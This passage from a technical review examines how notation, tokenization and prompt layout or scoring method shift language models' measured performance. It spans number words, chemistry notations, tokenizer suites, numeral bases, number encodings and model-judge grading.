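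Both models did significantly better with familiar symbols, and o1-mini solved nearly everything with them. Without them, neither model was consistent. Marking the operation with an unfamiliar symbol or word did not reliably help, even though it shows where the operation goes as clearly as a plus sign does. When the number words were invented, adding an invented word for the operation made the puzzles harder on average than leaving the operation out, perhaps because the models mistook the word for another number.

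A plus sign also gives away part of the solution, since much of the puzzle is finding the hidden operation. In Larkin and Simon's terms, "A B" and "A + B" are not informationally equivalent. The gap in o1-mini's performance between the two therefore shows that it could do the arithmetic but had trouble discovering the rule. That gap would be a representation confound only if someone used the puzzles to measure arithmetic.

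The effects of hints support this reading. For puzzles with hidden operations, o1-mini improved when the prompt named the language or its base. Explaining that number words can contain hidden addition or multiplication helped less than naming the language. The name may have let the model recall how that language builds its numbers, so the improvement doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. The study used ten puzzles and two models that are now out of date, so it is better evidence of where those models failed than of what current models can do.

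It is easier to recognise that a word and a numeral mean the same number. Bhattacharya and colleagues also made pairs of simple puzzles in which the answer to "A B" was "fifty one" in one version and "51" in the other. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1-mini solved both.

A larger study suggests that this skill develops separately from arithmetic. Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, gave 49 open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "John has a total of 16 shirts" implies "John has a total of sixteen shirts". Models with extra mathematical training did better than their general-purpose versions at arithmetic, but not at matching numbers in different forms. Small models that had trained on this kind of sentence comparison were about as good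 at matching as large ones. The matching category also includes units, such as 40 mm and 4 cm, so it doesn't only test whether models can match "three" with "3".

### Several ways to write ethanol

Chemistry is a good place to compare notations because chemists have several standard ways to write the same molecule as text. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon atoms in a row and an oxygen atom at one end, with hydrogen atoms attached.

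| Notation | How it represents ethanol |
|---|---|
| SMILES | CCO |
| IUPAC name | ethanol |
| InChI | InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3 |
| MolJSON | A list of three atoms (C1, C2, O1) and a list of two bonds (C1 to C2, C2 to O1) |
| CML | Lists of atoms and bonds with labels, including the number of hydrogens on each atom |

A *SMILES* string lists a molecule's atoms in order along a path through the molecule. It usually leaves out hydrogens, puts branches in parentheses and uses numbers to show where a ring closes. The same molecule can have several SMILES strings. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on which end the path starts from. *Canonical* SMILES uses a fixed procedure to choose one of them.

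An *IUPAC name* follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. For example, "eth-" stands for two carbons and "-ol" for the oxygen-hydrogen group of an alcohol. *InChI*, an identifier for databases, starts with the formula and then describes how the atoms connect. *CML* and *MolJSON* are structured files that list every bond, so a reader doesn't have to reconstruct the connections from a path or a name.

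*Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) introduces MolJSON, a notation designed for language models, and compares it with older notations on the same tasks. One task tested reading by asking the model to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. Another tested writing by asking it to produce a molecule with certain atoms, rings and distances. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly.

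| Task | SMILES | IUPAC name | MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the shortest path | 92.2 | 82.7 | 98.5 |
| Writing a molecule to order | 64.0 | 76.3 | 95.3 |

The notation mattered more for writing than for reading. GPT-5 correctly converted 92.3% of SMILES strings into MolJSON, so it could usually read SMILES, but it got only 48.3% right when converting MolJSON into SMILES. A tester who asks for a SMILES string may therefore underestimate how well the model understands the molecule.

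In the writing tasks, the researchers used a setting that forces the output to follow a given layout, which helped MolJSON more than SMILES. For MolJSON, the layout covered every atom and bond, so it ruled out many badly formed answers. For SMILES, it only required the answer to contain a string, which could still describe an invalid molecule. MolJSON didn't have this advantage in the shortest-path task, where the model only had to give a number, and the gap between the two formats was much smaller.

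Translation can also be too easy. GPT-5-mini converted an older file format, MOL V2000, into MolJSON with 81.7% accuracy, but into SMILES with only 15.0%. Both MOL V2000 and MolJSON list atoms and bonds, and the model kept the original atom numbering in all its correct answers. It was probably copying the lists into a new layout without working out the molecule's structure.

A score close to zero in an unfamiliar notation can include many tasks that the model did not attempt. Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for 2,100 molecules in SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. The model returned an empty string 1,033 times and got 13 molecules right.

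Difficulty with SMILES may also affect general chemistry scores. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 203 hard questions, some of which required an answer in SMILES. The models scored between 11.6% and 27.8% overall, and differences in their SMILES scores accounted for about 82% of the variance in total scores. That figure overstates the effect of notation, because the SMILES questions count towards the total and the two scores would be related anyway. The SMILES questions also ask for whole molecular structures, so they don't test notation alone.

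A simpler test by Hu and colleagues better isolates the effect of notation. They gave the models common names of substances, such as quinine, and asked for either the IUPAC name or the SMILES string. Accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% for IUPAC names and from 29.4% to 56.6% for SMILES. Reasoning models could connect many substances with their properties, scoring about 90% on separate questions about them. But models may remember the IUPAC names of well-known substances, which would make naming look easier than it is for new ones.

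### No notation wins everywhere

Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, compared nine notations on eight tasks with 16 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models on four kinds of question. Hydrogen-bond donors are, roughly, oxygen or nitrogen atoms with hydrogen attached; ethanol has one. In the matching task, the model had to choose which of four molecules fitted a description, and in the writing task it had to produce the molecule itself.

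| Task | Model | SMILES | IUPAC name | MolJSON | CML | InChI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting atoms of one element | Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100 |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 81.5 | 91.0 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Counting hydrogen-bond donors | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 78.5 | 23.0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 57.5 | 92.0 | 45.5 |
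| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 81.0 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 68.2 |
| Matching a description | Qwen3-4B | 82.1 | 88.5 | 79.5 | 28.2 | 79.5 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.5 | 94.9 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 94.9 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Writing from a description | Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0 | 33.2 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 30.4 | 26.0 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |

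The best notation depends on the question. InChI is excellent for counting atoms because it starts with the formula, where the model can read off the answer. CML records how many hydrogens each atom has, which makes it easy to find hydrogen-bond donors. MolJSON also lists atoms and bonds but usually leaves out hydrogens, and it does much worse on that question. IUPAC names do well at matching descriptions, probably because the descriptions often contain pieces of these names.

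In some of these cases, the notation makes the question easier without requiring the model to understand more chemistry. Someone who tested atom counting only in InChI might conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 analyses structures perfectly. But it gets almost a quarter of the questions wrong in SMILES, where it has to count the atoms itself.

The size of the gaps also varies by model. When matching descriptions, Qwen3-4B scored 28.2% with CML, close to the 25% it would get by guessing, while GPT-5.4 Mini scored 92.3%. Four molecules in CML make a very long question, which may hurt the smaller model more.

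Raja and colleagues rank CML first overall because it was best or tied for best in 81 cases, followed by MolJSON with 75 and InChI with 72. They report 128 cases, but their results have 11 columns for 16 models, which makes 176.

The ranking also relies heavily on a doubtful task, in which models had to say whether two strings described the same molecule. Most models scored about 25% with six of the nine notations. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so the test may be flawed. Some pairs differed only in the spatial arrangement of their atoms, which canonical SMILES doesn't record. Without this task, InChI would lead with 71 wins, followed by CML with 67, canonical SMILES with 66, IUPAC names with 64 and MolJSON with 62.

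Special training can make a model depend more on one notation. ChemDFM-v2.0 is Qwen2.5-14B with further training on chemistry. With canonical SMILES, it matched 66.7% of descriptions correctly, compared with 16.7% for the original model. But when counting atoms in InChI, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 89.5% for the original. Depending on which test was used, the extra training would seem to have made the model either much better or worse at chemistry.

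### Length, familiarity and visible structure

Changing a problem's notation can change at least three possible causes of a format effect at once. The comparisons in this section differ in how well they separate these causes.

| Change of notation | Number of tokens | Familiarity | Visible structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard digits to Devanagari digits | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Canonical SMILES to another SMILES string | Nearly the same | Changes | May change |
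| SMILES to MolJSON | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The number of tokens cannot explain all the results. When Raja and colleagues ran 1,000 molecules through Qwen3's tokenizer, a typical molecule took 28 tokens in canonical SMILES, 47 as an IUPAC name and 101 in SELFIES. InChI, MolJSON and CML were longer still, yet these three were often best for questions about structure. In the experiment with scripts, by contrast, accuracy was lower when digits took more tokens. The extra tokens in MolJSON contain information that the model would otherwise have to work out, whereas splitting a digit into several tokens adds no information. GPT-5 also wrote less when given MolJSON, averaging 1,021 tokens to find a shortest path, compared with 1,854 for SMILES.

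The most familiar notation doesn't always give the best results. SMILES and IUPAC names are common in chemical databases, while MolJSON did not exist when the models in its first test were trained. But the general JSON layout is common in the computer code used to train models, so MolJSON wasn't entirely unfamiliar to them.

Changing the order of the atoms within SMILES is a cleaner test. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) asked models for the shortest path between two atoms, using canonical SMILES and strings that started at a different atom and took a random route through the molecule. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 89% right with canonical strings and did substantially worse with random ones. Token count can hardly explain the difference, because Raja and colleagues found that random strings were only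 about two tokens longer. Familiarity with canonical strings probably played a part, but a random route may also place neighbouring atoms far apart in the string, making the structure harder to follow.

Training a model on different notations doesn't necessarily teach it to convert between them. *MolReps* (Deng and Morris, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on 7,040 text questions covering 200 molecules. Most of the questions asked it to translate one notation into another. Accuracy rose from 4% to 75% on new questions about the same molecules, but went from 3.9% to 3.1% on 20 molecules that were not in the training questions.

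The model learned something about the notations, since the share of valid strings for new molecules rose from 20% to 58%. But it seems to have learned mostly which strings belonged to which molecules it had already seen. A tester who used only those molecules would have mistaken this for a general ability to translate. Training on many more molecules might produce that ability, but Deng and Morris leave testing this for future work.

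A tester could separate the effect of token count from that of familiarity by replacing the digits 0 to 9 with the letters A to J and explaining the code in the prompt. With spaces between the letters, each could take up about one token, and place value would still work the same way. If a model that receives standard digits one at a time did much worse with letters, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. The tester would also have to accept answers in standard digits, because otherwise the model might solve the problem but be marked wrong for an error in converting the answer to letters.

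## Models trained on different tokenizers and number codes

Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits for a model that was already trained, so their experiment could not show what the model would have learned by training on those groupings. To find that out, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. Comparing existing models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3 would not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because they also differ in architecture, training text and length of training.

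### Fourteen models, fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), to remove these other differences. They trained fourteen models with the same architecture, number of training steps and mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Each model uses the tokenizer of an existing model and is named after that model, but TokSuite's GPT-2 model, for example, shares only its tokenizer with OpenAI's GPT-2.

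The models also started from the same weights, since different random starting weights lead to slightly different models. The researchers merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each entry a single random vector, so the token "dog" started with the same vector in every model whose tokenizer includes it. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting the table of token vectors, which is larger for tokenizers with more tokens.

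The test has about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Most are variations on 40 very easy ones, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated these and then altered them in ways that occur in real text. The researchers chose questions that most of the models could answer in their original form. They measured each model's drop in accuracy on the altered questions as a share of its original accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 72% counts as a loss of 20%.

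The table shows these losses, in per cent, for four of the models and the average of all fourteen. It leaves out three of the eleven categories.

| Change to the question | Average | TokenMonster | ByT5 | XGLM | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styled characters, such as circled letters (English) | 53 | 51 | 53 | 11 | 59 |
| Optional accent marks (other languages) | 44 | 33 | 44 | 49 | 55 |
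| Different keyboard or script (other languages) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Scientific diagrams and notation (English) | 28 | 10 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language (English) | 22 | 21 | 17 | 29 | 17 |
| Typos and other noise (other languages) | 21 | 18 | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| Typos and other noise (English) | 15 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes (English) | 11 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
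| All eleven categories | 24 | 17 | 22 | 22 | 26 |

ByT5's tokenizer makes every byte a token, so its vocabulary needs only 259 tokens. This limits the damage from a typo. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into two other tokens, "doct" and "ro". ByT5 receives the same six letters with the last two swapped.

TokenMonster did best overall, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and was built from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it benefits from giving a word the same tokens wherever the word appears. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another for "hello" after a space, while TokenMonster uses the same one for both.

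Styled characters barely reduce XGLM's performance because its tokenizer first converts them to plain ones. This removes the format effect by discarding information. The tokenizer also converts a superscript 2 to an ordinary 2, so m² and m2 become the same input.

Writing numbers as words, such as "fifteen" for 15, also lowered accuracy in English by 35% on average, and by at least 28% in every model. All fourteen models correctly identified m^3 as a unit of volume when it was in plain text, but only eight did when it had LaTeX's dollar signs around it, and only two when the 3 was also in braces.

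### How much of the ranking is due to the tokenizer

Most of the models differ only slightly. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 model three times from different random starting weights, with average losses of 24%, 26% and 27%. Thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers have losses between 22% and 27%, so chance could explain much of their ranking. TokenMonster's 17% is clearly outside this range. ByT5's advantage is more convincing for spelling mistakes in English than overall.

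The two unusual tokenizers also had lower average accuracy on the unaltered questions, at 76% for TokenMonster and 80% for ByT5, compared with 88% for Qwen-3. Multiplying these averages by the average share of accuracy retained gives a rough estimate of accuracy on the altered questions, about 63% for TokenMonster and 65% for Qwen-3. TokenMonster lost less accuracy, but the two would perform about equally well on messy text.

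A further experiment shows that a small relative loss can be misleading. The researchers converted the Gemma-2 model's token probabilities into byte probabilities after training, which reduced its average relative loss from 26% to 17%, the same as TokenMonster's. But the conversion also lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions from 86% to 65%, so by the same rough estimate, the model answered fewer of the altered questions correctly than before.

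TokSuite can't show which feature of a tokenizer matters, because its fourteen tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, splitting method and treatment of special characters all at once. Separating the effects of these features would require building new tokenizers that differ in only one feature at a time.

### Equal tokens or equal text

All fourteen models were trained on about 100 billion tokens. Because ByT5 uses single-byte tokens, it was trained on only about 100 GB of text, while Gemma-2 was trained on 471 GB. Using the same amount of text for every model would have required almost five times as many training steps for ByT5 as for Gemma-2. Altıntaş and colleagues considered unequal steps the greater problem, because the number of steps strongly affects how good a model becomes. Developers also usually plan training in tokens.

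They checked this choice by retraining four of the models on identical text. The Comma model, whose tokenizer produces the most tokens of the four, needed 62% more steps than Llama-3.2. The table shows the average loss in both versions.

| Tokenizer | Same number of tokens | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 22% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 | 26% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 26% | 23% |
| Qwen-3 | 26% | 25% |

The overall level hardly changed, so the amount of training text doesn't explain why the models are fragile. But Comma had the smallest loss of the four in the first version and not in the second. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, which were trained on the least text and are the subject of the paper's strongest claims. Less training text would normally hurt a model, so it probably isn't the reason for their robustness, although it may help explain their lower accuracy on the unaltered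 questions.

### Base 10 or base 1000

TokSuite's questions need little calculation, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested addition and multiplication directly in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*. They observed that a tokenizer with three-digit chunks in effect writes numbers in base 1000, since it has a separate symbol for each value from 0 to 999. In that base, the three digits of 8302080 are 8, 302 and 80.

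They bypassed the usual tokenizers and gave models numbers in base 10, 100 or 1000. The models used the architecture of Pythia, a family of open models, and had 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Some started from random weights and others from trained Pythia weights. They then trained each model on 8,192 to 524,288 problems with numbers of up to ten decimal digits.

Among the models trained from scratch, those using base 10 needed the least data to reach a given level of performance. The advantage did not shrink as the models got larger, and for multiplication it grew with more data. Misaligned chunks, which caused GPT-3.5's mistakes in addition, can't explain this advantage, because digits in a true base-1000 number always line up by place value, as they do in base 10.

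Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a model sees each symbol. A larger base makes numbers shorter but gives the model more symbols to learn.

| Base | Symbols | Length of a nine-digit number | Possible pairs of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 1000 | 1,000 | 3 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 sums of random nine-digit numbers. In base 10 there are 9,000 columns to add, so each pair of digits, such as 3 + 5, comes up about 90 times. In base 1000 there are 3,000 columns and a million possible pairs, so a given pair, such as 302 + 529, has about a 0.3% chance of coming up. The model can't learn these sums one by one, so it has to learn how the symbols relate to each other, even though the token IDs don't show that 302 and 303 are consecutive.

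Base 3, which adults learned with invented symbols, needs only three digits, but its numbers are about twice as long as in decimal. Longer sequences also give more chances for the alignment mistakes that Bie and colleagues found.

Base 10 had much less of an advantage when Zhou and colleagues started from pretrained Pythia models, and all three bases did about equally well at addition. Pythia's own tokenizer uses chunks of up to three digits, so its earlier training should have favoured base 1000. Base 10 may make up for its unfamiliarity by being easier to learn, or the choice of base may matter less once a model has seen a lot of text. The second explanation would mean that three-digit tokens are less of a disadvantage for frontier models.

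The models did not learn to add numbers of any length in any of the three bases. Zhou and colleagues tested a trained 1.4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 sums in which one number was longer than any it had trained on, and it got all of them wrong. In all three bases, models often added the part of the number that fit the lengths they had trained on and ignored the rest, a failure that a test with shorter numbers would not have revealed.

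### One token for each number

Researchers can also design a special code for numbers instead of choosing between long and short chunks. *Interleaving Text and Number Embeddings to Solve Mathemathics Problems* (2024) describes an early scheme by François Charton that uses separate tokens for the sign, the digits and the power of ten, so 3.14 could become "+", "314" and "−2". Later codes represent an entire number as one token, with a vector calculated from the number's value.

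Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that encoding each number as a single token could save a lot of computation. They gave eight leading models of 2025 calculations with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all of the models compared and sorted numbers easily. Multiplication and division were hard without written reasoning, which could take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

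The simplest single-token code, xVal, multiplies one learned vector by the number, so the vector for 4 is twice as long as the vector for 2. But language models regularly rescale their vectors, which would erase this difference, so xVal first has to compress all numbers into the range from −5 to 5. It then can't represent very large and very small numbers precisely enough.

FoNE treats each decimal place as a dial. On the units dial, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 8 is eight tenths. Adding them gives one and a half turns, so the pointer ends at 5, the last digit of 15. For a number x, the units dial stores the sine and cosine of 2πx/10, and the dials for other places replace the 10 with other powers of ten. A model can therefore add two numbers by turning each dial separately.

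This shortcut doesn't work for multiplication. The tens digit of a product depends on several digits of both numbers, so the model has to recover the digits from the dials, multiply them, carry, and convert the result back into dial positions. Kreitner and colleagues prove that any method working on the dials must recover the digits.

Their own code, BitTokens, which they first released in 2025, uses the 64 bits with which most computers store decimal fractions. Each number is a sign, a significand between 1 and 2, and a power of two:

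value = (−1)^sign × significand × 2^(exponent − 1023).

The number 42 is 1.3125 × 2⁵, which gives these bits:

| Part | Number of bits | Bits for 42 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| Exponent | 11 | 10000000100 | 1028, and 1028 − 1023 = 5 |
| Significand | 52 | 0101, then 48 zeros | 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.3125 |

The significand always starts with 1, so the code leaves that bit out. BitTokens changes each 0 to −1 and keeps each 1. It also includes the bits of the reciprocal, 1/42, to make division easier, and combines the result with a learned vector that marks the token as a number. The model writes a number by predicting all its bits at once.

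In this code, doubling 42 changes only the exponent, because 42 is 1.3125 × 2⁵ and 84 is 1.3125 × 2⁶. More generally, a model can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their significands. It still has to learn to do this, but each bit it needs has its own place in the vector.

Kreitner and colleagues compared the codes by training small models similar to GPT-2 on ordinary text and 30 million examples of each type of calculation. BitTokens was nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing, and it did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. FoNE learned to add but had trouble with multiplication and division, as expected from the mathematics. The model with single-digit tokens consistently did better than the one with three-digit tokens, which matches the results for base 10 and base 1000.

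BitTokens did not perform best on every task. Models had trouble with powers and standard deviations under every code, even when trained on only one of these tasks. Ordinary digit tokens were better for calculating the mean of a list. They let a model work on the answer over several steps, one token at a time, while a single-token code requires the model to produce it in one step.

A code based on value would also remove some format effects, since 42 and 42.0 would reach the model as the same vector. But a program would first have to find the numbers in a text and decide what they mean, including ambiguous ones such as 4.359. A mistake here would give the model the wrong number with no sign that the original was unclear. Kreitner and colleagues leave this step, and tests on mathematical word problems, to future work.

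### Replacing the tokenizer of a trained model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers try to change how an existing model handles numbers. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B and reached 98% to 99% accuracy on an arithmetic test with numbers of up to five digits. The calculator at first lined numbers up by their last digit, as people do on paper, which caused serious problems. It worked once they switched to the first digit, which is how Llama's tokenizer groups numbers. The original tokenizer therefore still affected whether the calculator worked, even though the model no longer did the arithmetic itself.

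Another study presented at ICML in 2026, *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, compared three alternatives to byte-pair encoding: moving a model to a tokenizer with more regular digit chunks, representing numbers with special codes, and using models that read bytes. It tested plain arithmetic, problems with arithmetic hidden in a text, and general language ability. None of the alternatives offered a better combination of arithmetic and language ability than byte-pair encoding.

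This result is more cautious than that of Kreitner and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because an alternative can be better at arithmetic and still fail this comparison if it is worse at language. Kreitner and colleagues also gave their small models millions of practice calculations and judged the models' language ability only by how well they predicted text, which is a less demanding test than answering questions.

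Switching a trained model to a new tokenizer may itself cause some of the loss in language performance. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B the Qwen 2 tokenizer and trained the changed model to imitate the original. The changed model came close to the original on three of seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers switched the model to bytes instead, it became worse at following instructions. A model trained on bytes from the start might not have this weakness, so a poor score after such a switch is weak evidence against the new tokenizer.

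### Larger models and longer training

The controlled experiments use small models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 version of TokSuite at three sizes to see whether size matters. The average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. They conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size, training time or data.

Their results for models from other developers don't fit this conclusion well. The table compares the average loss of three TokSuite models with that of larger models that use the same tokenizers and were trained for far longer.

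| Tokenizer | TokSuite model | Developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 26% | 11% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 26% | 13% (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Llama-3.2 | 26% | 17% (Llama-3.2-3B) |

Altıntaş and colleagues call these improvements modest, but Qwen3-8B lost less than half as much as the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference. It also lost less than the TokenMonster model. Qwen's developers used different data and methods, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from longer training.

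The improvement also depended on the kind of change. LaTeX formulas reduced the accuracy of the Qwen-3 model in TokSuite by 26% but did not reduce Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-8B still lost 30% of its accuracy with styled characters and 32% with optional accent marks. Familiarity may explain the pattern, since training text contains plenty of LaTeX but probably few sentences in circled letters.

The TokSuite models also lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason before answering. Instruction tuning reduced the average loss of Llama-3.2-1B from 21% to 16%, but left that of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged at 19%. The effect of reasoning is unknown, because the test only compares the probabilities a model gives to the four answers.

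## Question wording, answer format and scoring

TokSuite compares only the probabilities of four answers. Other tests let the model write freely, and then a program or a second model scores the text. Some of the apparent sensitivity to question wording comes from this scoring.

### Layouts that moved scores by 76 points

The best-known evidence that trivial changes to a prompt matter comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They changed only the layout of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the content of the instructions and worked examples the same. They varied the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", the capitalization, the line breaks, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals.

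With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. In a search through 320 layouts with GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The study still shapes how people think about prompts, although these models are long out of date.

In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to classify passages as being about gender, profession, race or religion. Its accuracy was 4.3% when the labels were written "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

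Those scores came from ranking the probabilities of the four answers. Sclar and colleagues also let the model write and checked whether its text began with the right answer. By that method the layout with colons did better, with 61.2% against 33.2%. A tester comparing the layouts would have reached opposite conclusions with the two scoring methods.

Layouts that suited one model did not reliably suit another. When one layout beat another for LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so for LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of layout can therefore change which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would put the lower-scoring model ahead by at least two points.

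### Three ways to mark an answer

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the three common scoring methods to find out how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

| Method | What it checks | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood scoring | Which option has the highest probability as the next text | The model would have started its answer with other words |
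| Rigid matching | Whether the answer fits the key or a fixed pattern | The key says "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years" |
| Model judge | Whether a second model thinks the answer means the same as the key | The judge misreads the answer |

A *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of a probability. If an option takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the scorer adds the two logarithms instead of multiplying. This method takes little compute and always yields a valid answer. But one of the prompts in the study included an instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows this instruction will put most of its probability on "I", so a scorer that looks for a letter at that point can compare only the tiny probabilities left for A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest of these may not be the one the model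 would have written four words later.

Hua and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each prompt and tested seven models on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, log-likelihood scoring put Gemma-2 anywhere between 25%, which is what guessing would score, and 90%. The standard deviation across the 12 prompts was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gemma-2 wrote its answers and a model judge marked them against the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, with an average accuracy of 90%. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't be more than about 0.025 apart.)

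The same thing happened with an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.018 and whose average score rose from 37% to 56%. This model is closely related to one in the 2023 study, so poor scoring probably explains part of the large gaps found there too. We can't say how much, because that study used other tasks and put solved examples in its prompts.

Rule-based scoring can also work well. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equal, so it can accept 1/2 when the answer key has 0.5. Its scores were about as stable across prompts as the judge's.

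### Where the wording still matters

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, support this less well than their results for easier tests. The table shows how closely the rankings of the same four open models agreed across prompts, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column comes from human graders, who marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts.

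| Benchmark | Rank agreement, log-likelihood | Rank agreement, judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

For four models, the agreement between two rankings is 1 − D/10, where D is the sum of the squared changes in rank. If the top two models swap places and the bottom two do the same, D is 4 and the agreement is 0.6. Average agreement on GPQA was below 0.6 even with the judge. Adding three proprietary models raises it to 0.90, but this doesn't help someone choosing among the other four. Agreement probably rises because the added models are far enough ahead to keep their places under any wording.

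The 52% figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because a question is taken off the list if its result changes on just one of the 12 prompts. If each prompt had a 5% chance of changing the result, only about 54% of questions would stay the same. The changes were still real. Random sampling didn't cause them, since the models always chose the most probable token, and the human graders agreed closely with each other and with the judge on GPQA. Gemma-2's average hardly moved because it gained about as many questions as it lost when the wording changed. Its overall GPQA score is therefore quite dependable, but a claim that it can solve a particular GPQA question is not.

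Some prompt changes affect models' answers more than others. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models from four open families kept to their most common answer when the prompt changed. On questions with a right answer, they did so for about 94% of prompts with new wording or spelling mistakes, 87% with a new layout, 83% with new labels for the options and 49% with the options shuffled. The last figure may be too low, because the paper explains how it matched new labels to the original options but not how it matched shuffled options. If it compared only letters, a model that still chose the right answer after it moved from A to C would count as inconsistent.

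The pattern is similar for personality questionnaires. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave them to 13 small open models, each playing several characters. In most models, changing the task instructions or the symbols that label the answer options shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the character description or the question did. They scored answers by token probabilities, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, and leave open whether another method would give the same pattern.

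### How far to trust a judge

Model judges are also prompted, so the format of their prompts may affect their judgments. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and these judges had no answer key.

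Grading is much easier for a judge model with an answer key, because it only has to compare two answers, not solve the problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using MATH, where a program can check the judge's marks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the program and 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. Even a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key.

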